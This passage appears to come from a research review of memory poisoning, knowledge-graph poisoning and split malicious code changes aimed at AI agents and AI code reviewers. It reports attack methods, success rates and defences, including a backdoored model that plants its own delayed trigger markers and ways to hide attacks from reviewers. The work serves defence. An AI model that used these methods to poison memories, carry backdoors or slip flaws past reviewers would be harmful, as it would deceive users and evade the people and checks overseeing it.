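The method can also hide genuine information, since much of what an agent learns comes from web pages and tools. Karunanidhi found that a mild penalty on untrusted sources made no detectable difference. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% in a memory where most untrusted notes were harmless but the answers came from trusted sources. When the true answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded them for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi's system adds a trust score, whereas *MemPoison* multiplies by the score, so the numbers may not carry over, but any source weighting involves the same trade-off.

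### Measuring the effect of each note

To test whether the planted notes caused a corrupted answer, Gao and colleagues remove them from what the agent retrieved and rerun the request with everything else unchanged. They then measure how far the answer moves away from the one the attacker wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Call the two planted notes $A$ and $B$, and write $s(A,B)$ for the score of the answer with both present, $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ for the scores with only one, and $s(\varnothing)$ for the score with neither. The effects of removing $A$, removing $B$ and removing both are

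$$\Delta_A = s(A,B) - s(B), \qquad \Delta_B = s(A,B) - s(A), \qquad \Delta_{AB} = s(A,B) - s(\varnothing)$$

and the interaction term is

$$\Omega = \Delta_A + \Delta_B - \Delta_{AB}.$$

In the hotel example, let $A$ be the note about partner hotels and $B$ the note that the Grand is the only partner in Leeds. Suppose the assistant's answer scores 0.9 for the Grand with both notes, 0.3 with only $A$, 0.2 with only $B$, and 0.1 with neither. Removing $A$ lowers the score by 0.7, removing $B$ lowers it by 0.6, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. The interaction term is $0.7 + 0.6 - 0.8 = 0.5$.

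The two separate effects add up to 1.3, more than the 0.8 that the notes achieve together, because most of the harm needs both notes and so disappears whichever one goes. Adding the effects counts that harm twice. Substituting the definitions gives

$$\Omega = \Delta_{AB} - \big(s(A) - s(\varnothing)\big) - \big(s(B) - s(\varnothing)\big),$$

which is the joint effect minus what each note would do alone. Here $A$ alone adds 0.2 and $B$ alone adds 0.1, leaving 0.5 that exists only in combination.

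Some extreme cases show how to read the term:

| How the notes work | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each does half the harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A does all the harm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Only the first row passes the leave-one-out test. The last row shows why testing notes one at a time can mislead an investigator. If the attacker has planted a spare note, removing either one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

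In *MemPoison*'s compositional cases, removing the planted notes together had an average effect of 0.478, and the average interaction was 0.176. If the two averages cover the same cases, the notes' separate contributions add up to $0.478 - 0.176 = 0.302$, and only about 37% of the measured effect came from the combination. In a benchmark made entirely of attacks like the one in the first row, the interaction would equal the joint effect.

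The average could combine cases that need both notes with cases in which one note has most of the effect. The scoring may also exaggerate the notes' separate contributions. It counts shared words, so a note that gets the assistant to mention the Grand can raise the score even if the assistant still books the Station Hotel. Either way, the benchmark's compositional rates are for attacks with several plausible pieces, and not all of those attacks would pass the stricter test.

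Among compositional cases in which every piece got through, removing the pieces reduced corruption from 86% to 2%. When the researchers deleted the planted notes from the store and let the agent search again, 90.5% of the corrupted answers became correct.

But the researchers knew which notes they had planted, and a defender has to find them before any repair can start. The defender may also have to find copies. Yang and colleagues track whether a planted instruction survives in its original entry or spreads when the agent writes up later sessions. If it spreads, deleting the original would leave the copies behind.

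### Attacks that plan for retrieval

*MemPoison* uses fixed cases, which are not adapted to the agent's search method or defences. *MemIncept* aims to show that an attacker can avoid the usual choice between an effective note that looks malicious and an innocent-looking note that does little. Its attack uses several ordinary-looking requests to leave records in the agent's memory that look harmless individually but are harmful together. An automated search selects the set of records for its joint effect and for the likelihood that the agent will retrieve it during a related task.

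In tests on several agents, the attack clearly outperformed attacks that used a single record. It succeeded about as often as openly malicious notes, but automated filters and human inspectors had difficulty flagging it. This makes the *MemPoison* results less reassuring, since agents there failed to retrieve every piece partly because the attack wasn't designed to make them do so. Defenders therefore can't rely on a large memory to keep the pieces apart when an attacker plans for their retrieval.

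### Attacks with one delayed write

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how often a single document from a stranger could plant their delayed attack. They ran six models on 700 test cases, which combined documents with false memories. When the models managed their own memories, they saved between 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of false memories about things like the user's preferences. They saved between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of those meant to change what an agent does.

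The researchers then tested retrieval and use separately. On tasks related to the false memory, agents that had retrieved it followed it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. These figures exclude attacks that failed at an earlier stage. Across all stages combined, attacks on related tasks succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases for agents' actions and 41% to 74% for conversations.

Since the whole attack passes through one document, a scanner can look for it there, and the best scanner scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text. The same study also tested a carefully tuned instruction not to save such memories. With Kimi K2.6, the instruction held the attack's success rate to 6.2% on preferences and similar matters, but an attack adapted to the instruction raised the rate to 64.6%.

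Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to compare six classes of memory attack and test whether detectors made for prompt injection would catch them. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, and each attack case contains one planted payload. One class repeats its message across the agent's inputs so that an automatic summary will treat it as important. Each repetition carries the same harmful message, so this class isn't compositional either.

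Two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases on average and Hermes in 67%. Of the attacks that got into memory, 17% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Hermes saves notes more freely and always loads them, which makes it more useful on long tasks but also easier to attack.

The detectors' results show how much depends on the wording of the planted item:

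| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection of explicit commands and similar signs | Detection of plausible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |

DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a much larger language model, had the best balance between detection and false alarms but still missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of plausible attacks to 47%, the highest of any detector, and its false-alarm rate to 5%. Each of these attacks had only one piece, so the results support Karunanidhi's finding that plausible wording is enough to get past many filters.

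### A model that plants its own trigger

In the attacks so far, an outsider writes something into the memory of an honest agent. In *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a dishonest provider who releases a model that passes safety tests and turns harmful after the agent has used it for a while. They trained a model to leave hidden markers in otherwise normal answers. The agent saves material from those answers in its memory, and when it later retrieves the markers, they trigger harmful behaviour in the model. The rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% to around 90%, with no further action by the attacker.

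The harmful part of this attack is in the model itself, so reviewing the notes cannot reveal it. The markers look like part of a normal answer and would presumably do nothing in an agent that ran another model. This makes the attack different from both a single delayed write by an outsider and the usual compositional attack. Whether the notes would pass the leave-one-out test depends on whether the model reacts to one marked note or needs several.

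Testing the model with an empty memory misses the attack by design. A tester could instead let an agent build up memory over many tasks, repeat the safety tests, and compare the results with those for the same model with an empty memory. This would expose a change of this size if the tests covered the behaviour the provider had chosen.

### The models in these tests

*MemPoison* used seven downloadable, open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-32B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash). Pulipaka and colleagues used newer models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

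In *MemPoison*, the more capable models were no better at resisting compositional attacks. Without defences, these attacks corrupted GPT-5's answers most often, at 60%, followed by Gemini-3 Flash at 59% and DeepSeek-V3 at 58%. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest rate, at 43%. More capable models may be better at drawing the conclusion that the attacker's notes suggest. They may also follow their notes more faithfully, since the same three large models had the highest corruption rates for single harmful records, which require no combining. Dormant attacks worked best on the two models with eight billion parameters, at 83% each.

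Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate of saving false memories suggests that training can help. It remained fairly resistant when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it other companies' memory set-ups, at least for memories meant to change an agent's actions. But once such a memory was in place and Claude had retrieved it for a related task, Claude followed it 60% of the time.

Yang and colleagues ran their main tests in November 2026 on GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems and found all five susceptible. They planted one passage per run, so their results show that single-write attacks still work on a newer model, but not how that model would handle several plausible notes.

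## Experiments on knowledge graphs

Knowledge graphs are designed to combine facts, whereas planted notes in an agent's memory combine only if the agent happens to retrieve them together. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two stored links: Cardiff is located in Wales, and Wales is part of the United Kingdom. Software that follows both links can answer that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom even if nobody wrote that down.

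A false conclusion can arise in the same way. Suppose one document mentions a bakery in Georgia, meaning the American state, and another gives Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia, meaning the country. Both statements are true. If the software treats the two Georgias as one place, it will conclude that the bakery is in a country whose capital is Tbilisi. Neither document contains this false conclusion, so a reviewer of either one has nothing to object to. Removing either document also removes the error, so if someone had planted the pair, it would pass the leave-one-out test.

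Researchers studied this kind of inference before language models began answering questions from graphs. Graph embeddings represent each thing and each type of link as a list of numbers, which a program uses to estimate whether a missing link is true. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, defined three patterns that such programs can learn. In symmetry, a link also holds in reverse, as with marriage. In inversion, one link implies a different one in reverse, as "parent of" implies "child of". Composition joins two links into a third:

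$$(x, r_1, z) \land (z, r_2, y) \Rightarrow (x, r, y)$$

Here $x$ could be Cardiff, $z$ Wales and $y$ the United Kingdom. A program that has learned a pattern assigns high confidence to the conclusion once the premises are in the graph, so an attacker can produce that confidence without adding the conclusion itself. Only composition has two premises, and one of them may already be in the graph.

### Where a check could go

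Most of the recent experiments concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds material relevant to a question and gives it to a language model, which writes the answer. Microsoft's GraphRAG and a lighter alternative, LightRAG, first turn the material into a graph. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in GraphRAG. A language model extracts things and the links between them from passages of text, as in *SHREK*. The software then merges the results into one graph and groups closely connected things into clusters, and a language model summarises each cluster.

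A defender could check the source text, each extracted fact, the way a new fact links to those already in the graph, or the final answer. Checks on the text or on single facts review one item at a time, and they come too early to catch the Georgia mistake, which happens at the merge. There are also too many facts for people to review each one. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) turned just two volumes of UK building guidance into a graph with 22,751 links.

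### Older attacks work less well on graphs

PoisonedRAG, an attack on ordinary text retrieval, plants passages that give a wrong answer to a question the attacker expects. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it on four sets of about 300 questions each, all of which required combining facts. The table shows the percentage of questions the systems got wrong under attack.

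| Subject of the questions | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88 | 58 | 60 |
| Geography | 72 | 59 | 62 |
| Medicine | 70 | 59 | 57 |
| Cybersecurity | 97 | 68 | 63 |

Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. The language model that extracts facts may leave out the planted claim, or describe the matter correctly if it processes true and false text together. Retrieval also favours entities with many links, and a newly planted entity has few.

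*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop when counting only answers that matched the one the attacker wanted. PoisonedRAG succeeded 80% of the time on ordinary retrieval and between 11% and 46% of the time on three graph systems. The lowest rate was for a GraphRAG mode that searches summaries of clusters, because a few planted sentences have little influence on the summary of a large cluster.

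This protection comes from how the systems extract and rank facts, not from any check for falsehood. Attacks designed for graphs therefore regain much of the effectiveness that other attacks lose against these systems.

### Attacks that insert false facts

Liang and colleagues designed an attack that replaces a fact on which the answers to several questions depend. In their example, the attacker plants a false claim about which technique the Stuxnet malware uses, which makes the answers to both "How do I detect it?" and "How do I stop it?" wrong. The attack made systems answer up to 98% of questions incorrectly.

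The attack starts with a false statement that a malware expert could immediately reject, and links between facts spread the damage. The attack also adds supporting facts about the false technique, which raised its success by 40 to 60 percentage points. The pieces work together, but the attack is not strictly compositional because the false statement is unacceptable by itself.

Zhao and colleagues added false links directly to Freebase, a ready-made public graph, rather than through text. For each question, they added up to 20 links to a neighbourhood of about 4,200 links, using only things and link types already in the graph. As a control, they added the same number of false links at random. The table gives each system's F1 score on 1,628 questions. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

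| System | No attack | Random false links | Chosen false links |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70 | 67 | 38 |
| GCR | 71 | 70 | 64 |
| G-retriever | 52 | 52 | 46 |
| SubgraphRAG | 67 | 66 | 50 |

The chosen links did more harm because they completed chains leading from the subject of the question to a wrong answer. In one case the added links included Germany as the nationality of Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, and Dutch as an official language of Chile. The second is easy to identify as false. Usually a single false link completed a chain that was otherwise true, and the other added links were redundant. Removing any one of them would therefore often change nothing, whereas the leave-one-out test requires that each removal prevent the harm.

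In the two systems that Zhao and colleagues examined more closely, retrieval picked up at least one planted link for more than 90% of questions, but the language model didn't always rely on it. On a harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG repeated a planted answer only about half the time after retrieving one. The performance of models that were better at using graphs tended to drop more when the graph was wrong. Similarly, the more capable models in *MemPoison* were no safer from planted notes.

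Chen and colleagues' attack in *KEPo* is harder to classify. It places a false fact in an invented history, in which a true fact gradually gives way to the false one. Each step may sound reasonable, but the last is false, and the whole story arrives in one document, so a reviewer can see all of it at once. When GraphRAG searched individual facts, the attack produced the attacker's answer 72% of the time on average. Linking several planted documents to one another, which is the closest *KEPo* comes to an attack spread over several writes, raised this only to 73%.

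These success rates depend heavily on the test. Liang and colleagues' attack reached 98% at best in their own experiments, but averaged 54% when Chen and colleagues ran it on GraphRAG in the same search mode. When He adapted it to building regulations, it succeeded on 22 of 150 questions (15%), where success meant that the answer omitted the correct value, contained the planted one and was not a refusal. Before running the tests, He had predicted that this attack would beat one modelled on PoisonedRAG, but the older method succeeded on 33 questions. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It is therefore not settled whether an attack designed for graphs is more dangerous to them than the older method.

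### Edits that look harmless individually

Wen and colleagues came closest to a compositional attack by altering existing text instead of adding to it. Software that builds a graph must link "the president", "she" and a surname when they all refer to one person. Small changes to such wording can make the software store one person as several, which breaks the chains of links that run through that person. Each edited sentence still reads normally and means much the same.

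The researchers changed 60 of the 134,072 words (0.045%) in their copy of Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. They report that accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. The choice of words mattered, since swapping words for synonyms without regard to these references lowered accuracy only to 85%.

The test used only 20 to 30 questions per document. With 20 questions, a fall from 95% to 50% means 10 correct answers instead of 19. The attack makes the system generally unreliable rather than steering it to a particular answer. The damage probably builds up gradually, so most of it would presumably remain if one of the 60 edits were removed. The attack would therefore fail the leave-one-out test even though no single edit looks harmful. Wen and colleagues made all the changes before building the graph, so the experiment doesn't show how editors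 would react to them one by one.

A second attack in the same paper changes the facts or tone of a few passages to steer the answers to chosen questions. It succeeded 91% of the time on average with three rewritten passages and 56% of the time with only one, so most of its successes didn't require combining passages.

None of the four studies tested the case in the Georgia example, where true or plausible facts arrive as separate writes and are harmful only together. The studies show that multi-link inference can carry an error far from where it entered, but they provide much less evidence about whether an attacker can produce the error without writing anything false.

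### Checks that compare facts

The defences in these studies mostly examined the wording of a passage or a question.

| Study | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Rewording the question; letting the model use its own knowledge; comparing the reasoning behind three answers; filtering statistically unusual text; labelling sources by trust | Trust labels cut success from 89% to 46%; the others did little |
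| Chen and colleagues | Rewording the question; telling the model to ignore planted instructions; scanning for suspicious text | Success fell by less than one percentage point |
| Wen and colleagues | Filtering statistically unusual text; asking a language model to spot tampering; comparing each passage's meaning with the original | Caught at most 12% of altered passages |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | – |

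The trust labels depend on knowing where text came from, and the researchers already knew which text deserved the lower score. The statistical filter had to flag 60% of clean text to catch 80% of the planted text written by one model, and it was hardly better than guessing on text written by another. None of these defences compared stored facts with one another. Even a crude comparison might have exposed Wen and colleagues' edits, since only 28% of the original links in GraphRAG's graph of the war article remained after the edits changed 60 words. Some of that difference may be normal, because a language model can extract different links from the same text on different runs, but a defender could measure the usual amount and investigate anything well above it.

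Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, tested a defence that compares facts. It splits a question into steps and answers them in order, using the retrieved part of the graph. For the bakery, the first step is to find which place it is in, and the second is to find that place's capital. The defence flags the question if any step has no answer or more than one. It then tries to repair the evidence by searching the full graph, going back to try other answers until it finds a chain in which every step works.

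The researchers tested the defense on attacks like those of Liang and colleagues, using 300 attacked questions and 300 harmless ones from each of two collections. Depending on the system and the collection, it flagged 71% to 83% of attacked questions and 6% to 9% of harmless ones. Repair recovered the correct answer for 61% to 85% of attacked questions, and 98% to 99% of harmless questions kept their correct answers. Keeping those answers correct matters because most flags in ordinary use would be false alarms. If 10 questions in 10,000 were under attack, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 8% would give 8 correct detections and about 800 false alarms. With this defense, a false alarm mostly just adds some computing.

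These results cover only questions with two links, and the question collections came with the correct steps already worked out. Many ordinary questions also have several right answers, such as which languages people speak in Switzerland, and the rule as described would flag those too. (Almost half of the questions in the set that Zhao and colleagues used for the scores above have more than one.)

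The repair also works only if the true facts are still in the graph, which is a reasonable assumption for attacks that only add material. But Wen and colleagues' edits destroy true links, so the defence might detect a broken chain but lack the facts to repair it. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) reports that cutting the links that bridge other facts makes a system retrieve less of the evidence it needs. It suggests keeping alternative paths to the same evidence, but doesn't test this.

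Whether the defence caught a true compositional attack would depend on what else the graph contained. If the graph listed both Atlanta and Tbilisi as capitals of Georgia, the second step would have two answers and the defence would flag the question. If it listed only Tbilisi, each step would have exactly one answer and the defence would miss the false conclusion.

Other systems compare facts earlier, while building the graph. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) distinguishes facts that can't both be true from facts that were true at different times or differ only in how specific they are. It also requires each fact to follow rules about which kinds of things can have which links. *WorldDB* (2026), a memory store for agents, compares each new link with the existing ones before saving it and can flag a contradiction. Such checks might catch Bachelet's second nationality, but they would miss the two facts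 about Georgia, which don't contradict each other. A store that settled conflicts by keeping the newest fact would keep the false one in Chen and colleagues' invented histories, since it always comes last.

He checked the graph against a table of 145 trusted values from the regulations and deleted any link that contradicted the table. The share of attacked questions answered correctly rose from 42% to 45%, which was within the normal variation between runs. The table covered only about half of the questions. The planted text also tended to claim that a different rule applied, which contradicted no value in the table, and deleting a link did not stop the text from reaching the model as ordinary passages. Filtering out passages from unapproved documents raised the share of correct answers to 86%.

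He also tested a check on the final answer. If a second model couldn't confirm every sentence from its cited source, the system withheld the answer and advised the user to consult the original text. The attack's success rate fell from 16% to 5%, but only because the system refused 72% of the attacked questions. Accuracy on unattacked questions fell from 90% to 15%.

All of these comparisons except He's table check for disagreement within the graph or between the graph and its sources. A patient attacker can supply facts that agree, as one encyclopedia hoaxer did with invented articles that supported one another.

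## Experiments on code review

Researchers can test an attack on code by running the program and trying the attack, whereas in the memory and graph experiments they had to judge from an answer whether it had worked. Wang and colleagues ran all 208 attacks in their benchmark, which target ten real open-source projects, including the web frameworks Django and Flask and the ticketing software Pretix. Every attack passed the leave-one-out test. Two people also independently checked that each attack was realistic and that its pieces looked like plausible work, and the researchers dropped any case on which the two couldn't agree. The median attack has three pieces, and 95% have two or three.

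### The same attack in four forms

Wang and colleagues presented each attack to AI reviewers in four ways:

- **Whole:** the entire attack in one pull request.
- **Split:** one pull request for each piece.
- **Mixed:** the split version, with 16 genuine pull requests from the project's own history in between.
- **Merged:** each piece combined with a genuine change in a single pull request, under a description that plausibly explains both.

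The final flaw is the same in all four, so any difference in detection beyond chance comes from the presentation. The reviewers were three products (Alibaba's OpenCodeReview, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot code review), each running on two models. They reviewed one pull request at a time and could consult the current code and the project's history. A detection counted only if the reviewer identified what the attack made possible and traced it to a pull request that contained part of the attack. The table gives detection rates in percent.

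| Reviewing system | Whole | Split | Mixed | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 79 | 66 | 69 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| Copilot with GPT-5.4 mini | 64 | 65 | 59 | 54 |
| Copilot with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 | 62 | 56 | 51 |
| OpenCodeReview with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 60 | 55 | 46 |
| OpenCodeReview with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42 | 47 | 34 | 29 |

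Splitting an attack never lowered the detection rate, and raised it by one to five points for five of the six systems. One reason is that the earlier pieces are already in the code when the last one arrives. Another is that a split attack goes through several reviews, any of which can catch it. Three independent reviews, each with a 26% chance of catching an attack, would together have about a 60% chance. Splitting could therefore make each review less likely to catch the attack without lowering the overall rate. *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control* (Hills, Caspary and Stickland, 2026) found instead that gradual changes were harder to catch, so the effect of splitting probably depends on the setting.

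Mixing in genuine changes lowered detection by 5 to 13 points compared with the split version, and merging lowered it by 10 to 18. Merging gives the reviewer both more code to read in each pull request and an innocent explanation for it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) isolates the effect of the words by changing only the text around the code, in tests on eight models. The text affected how readily the models flagged code but not how well they distinguished flawed code from sound code, since detections and false alarms rose and fell together. A reviewer that assessed the code before reading the author's description might therefore catch more of the merged attacks, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

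The size of each drop is uncertain because every system reviewed each version of an attack only once. A second run could easily shift a result by five percentage points, or about ten of the 208 attacks. The direction is more reliable, since all six systems did worse on both the mixed and the merged versions.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified which reports counted as detections, without information about which system had written each report or how the attack had been presented. The same model powered one of the reviewers, but that reviewer had the lowest scores, so there is no obvious sign of bias towards its own reports. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, but the paper doesn't report how often their labels matched the model's.

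### One view or one change at a time

The most useful result for defenders comes from a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues varied the number of genuine changes from 0 to 24. The reviewers saw the changes either one at a time or all together. All three products ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives detection rates in percent.

| Reviewer | In turn, no genuine changes | In turn, 24 genuine changes | One view, no genuine changes | One view, 24 genuine changes |
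|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60 | 50 | 56 | 16 |
| Claude Code | 71 | 60 | 67 | 22 |
| Copilot | 62 | 54 | 61 | 22 |

With no genuine changes, reviewing changes one after another and reviewing them all at once worked about equally well. With 24 genuine changes, reviewing them one after another caught 50% to 60% of the attacks, while reviewing them all at once caught 16% to 22%. A project that replaced its ordinary reviews with one large review before each release could therefore lose most of its protection, even though the reviewer would see every piece of the attack.

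The reviewers in the first group could look up earlier changes, but this accounts for only part of their advantage. When the researchers blocked access to the history, with 16 genuine changes mixed in, detection fell from 55% to 44% for OpenCodeReview, from 65% to 61% for Claude Code and from 56% to 52% for Copilot. Without the history, reviewers could still find the earlier pieces in the current code.

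Review in turn has an advantage in this comparison, because a three-piece attack mixed with 24 genuine changes gets 27 reviews instead of one. The extra chances to catch a piece can't explain much of the gap, since giving several reviews to an attack with no genuine changes around it raised detection by only one to four points. But a reviewer that handles 27 changes at once may also spend less effort on each. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if both methods had the same total time and computing power.

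### More text is not more evidence

A reviewer who sees all the changes at once still has to work out which ones are harmful in combination. There are 351 pairs and 2,925 triples among 27 changes, and an attacker has no reason to point out the harmful combination.

The length of the text may matter less than what it contains. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a single fact in a longer text and asked small language models to retrieve it. These models divide a limited amount of attention among everything in view. The share that goes to the relevant text is

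$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s^*$ measures how well that text matches what the model is looking for, and each $s_j$ does the same for another part of the text. Suppose the relevant text has a weight $e^{s^*}$ of 1,000. Adding a thousand unrelated words with a weight of 0.1 each reduces its share only to 91%, while adding one passage that matches equally well reduces it to 50%.

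Liu's results fit this account. Neutral filler left accuracy at about 97% or higher on four of five models, but filler written in the same form as the fact cut one model's accuracy to between 11% and 21%. Most of the loss came from statements that contradicted the fact, while statements that only resembled it had little effect. Genuine code changes resemble the pieces of an attack without contradicting them, so the result applies only partly to code review. The retrieval task was also artificial, and the models had at most three billion parameters.

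Other work on long texts separates finding evidence from combining it. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), strong models could find a single fact almost perfectly, in some cases among a million characters, but did worse when a question required several facts. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that accuracy on such questions fell to the level of the least visible fact, so missing one fact was enough to make the answer wrong. But models that reason at length before answering did about as well with a long, distracting text as with only the relevant facts. The weakness may therefore shrink as models improve, although *General Decision Models* (2026) found that recent models were still less accurate on longer inputs, and least accurate when the evidence was near the middle.

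In code review, extra context has helped in some studies and hurt in others. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight older models a summary and the changed lines, with or without details of the surrounding code and tests. All eight did worse with the details, although these added only about 500 tokens (word fragments). The test measured how many of the problems raised by human reviewers the models also found, and almost none of the code changes concerned security.

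In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found the opposite for attacks. They tested AI reviewers on 199 attacks, each made of three changes combined into one for review. Access to the full codebase cut the average share of missed attacks from about 25% to 16% across ten reviewers. They ran the software and confirmed that each flaw appeared only with the third change. They did not confirm that all three changes were necessary, so some attacks might fail the leave-one-out test.

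The two results are compatible if the effect of extra context depends on who chooses it. Kumar selected the extra material in advance and put it in the prompt, whereas the reviewers in *MOSAIC-Bench* could search the code for what they needed. *AACR-Bench* (2026) also favours agents that fetch context on demand, because material retrieved in advance often had little to do with the problem in the change. The same explanation fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which history helped reviewers that could consult it, while a large batch of changes in the same view overwhelmed them. Searching still requires some skill. The smallest model that Steinberg and Gal tested, Gemma-4-E4B, missed 60% of the attacks when it had only the combined change and 71% when it also had the codebase.

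### Finding both changes and missing the consequence

In the "trust this browser" attack, a reviewer found both relevant changes and described them correctly, but called them deliberate compromises between security and convenience and reported no security problem. It did not infer that a stolen cookie would now still work after a password reset. Better access to history could not have helped, because the reviewer had already found both changes. A reviewer in the supplier example could likewise note both changes without checking whether an intern could now pay themselves.

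Wang and colleagues give this as a representative case but don't count how often it happened. Other studies suggest that reviewers often look in the right place but reach the wrong conclusion. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 265 real changes that had left security flaws in software such as Firefox, OpenSSL (an encryption library) and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine). Eight models each found between 33% and 78% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw.

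Flaws in that study were harder to explain when their causes were spread across files. Reviewers found about 70% of flaws with a cause in one file but fewer than 40% of those with a cause in five or more, even among changes of similar size. The flaws were accidents, and each reviewer examined a single change, so they weren't compositional attacks.

A reviewer can also block a malicious change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 changes with a known flaw. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of them but identified the flaw in only 16. In all 16, the evidence was in or close to the changed files. It identified the flaw in none of the seven changes that required evidence from elsewhere.

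The researchers then gave a coding agent free access to the whole repository and ran it twice on each of three cases in which the evidence was elsewhere. It blocked the change in four of the six runs but did not name the real flaw in any of them. This is a very small test, but it suggests that search alone doesn't supply the missing connection. The danger is that a programmer fixes the reported problem, resubmits the change, and leaves the real flaw in place.

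Newer models do better at diagnosis. On the 265 real changes, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed, while GPT-5.6 Sol found four that GPT-6 Sol missed. Wang and colleagues used models older than either, so current models would probably catch more of their attacks.

### What separated caught attacks from missed ones

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used newer models as both attackers and reviewers. The attacking agents hid flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. All were memory-safety flaws, which could make a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The agents produced 1,088 working attacks.

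The reviewers were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6-Sol. They had to repair any flaw they found, and the researchers then tried the attack on the resulting code. A reviewer that reported a problem but fixed the wrong code got no credit. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked after review.

| Where the attack was hidden | Attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
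|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, written from a task description | 349 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One change, made to resemble a genuine fix | 312 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| A series of 50 to 199 genuine changes | 427 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

The third row is the closest to a compositional attack. In 423 of the 427 cases, the attacker had altered at least two of the genuine changes. But the researchers didn't check whether each alteration was necessary, so the row probably includes some attacks that would work with one alteration removed. The rows also involve different tasks, so the difference in their results may not be due only to how the attacks were hidden.

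A paired test isolates the effect of the genuine changes. Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of these attacks twice, once with the full series and once with only the altered changes and those that depended on them. The final code was the same both times. Sonnet 5 caught 80% of the attacks with the full series and 90% with the shorter one. Each attack got one review in each condition, so the number of reviews can't explain the difference, as it could in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

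The loss of 10 points is also much smaller than the 39 to 45 points that reviewers in one view lost in the earlier study, even though these series were longer. Sonnet 5 is a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, could build and run the code, and was warned that a flaw might appear only when several changes combine. Running a program may also confirm a memory error more easily than a loophole in a login system. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most. A defender couldn't reproduce the shorter view exactly, because the researchers made it knowing which changes the attacker had altered.

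The researchers compared how reviewers behaved when they missed an attack and when they caught one. Each cell gives the percentage of reviews in which the behaviour occurred, first for reviews that missed the attack, then for those that caught it.

| Behaviour | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed none of the attacker's lines (series only) | 38 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 36 / 0 |
| Never built or ran any code | 16 / 2 | 43 / 25 | 0 / 0 |
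| Wrote no test input of its own | 60 / 27 | 74 / 65 | 52 / 15 |
| Ran the project's existing tests | 27 / 19 | 14 / 7 | 57 / 33 |

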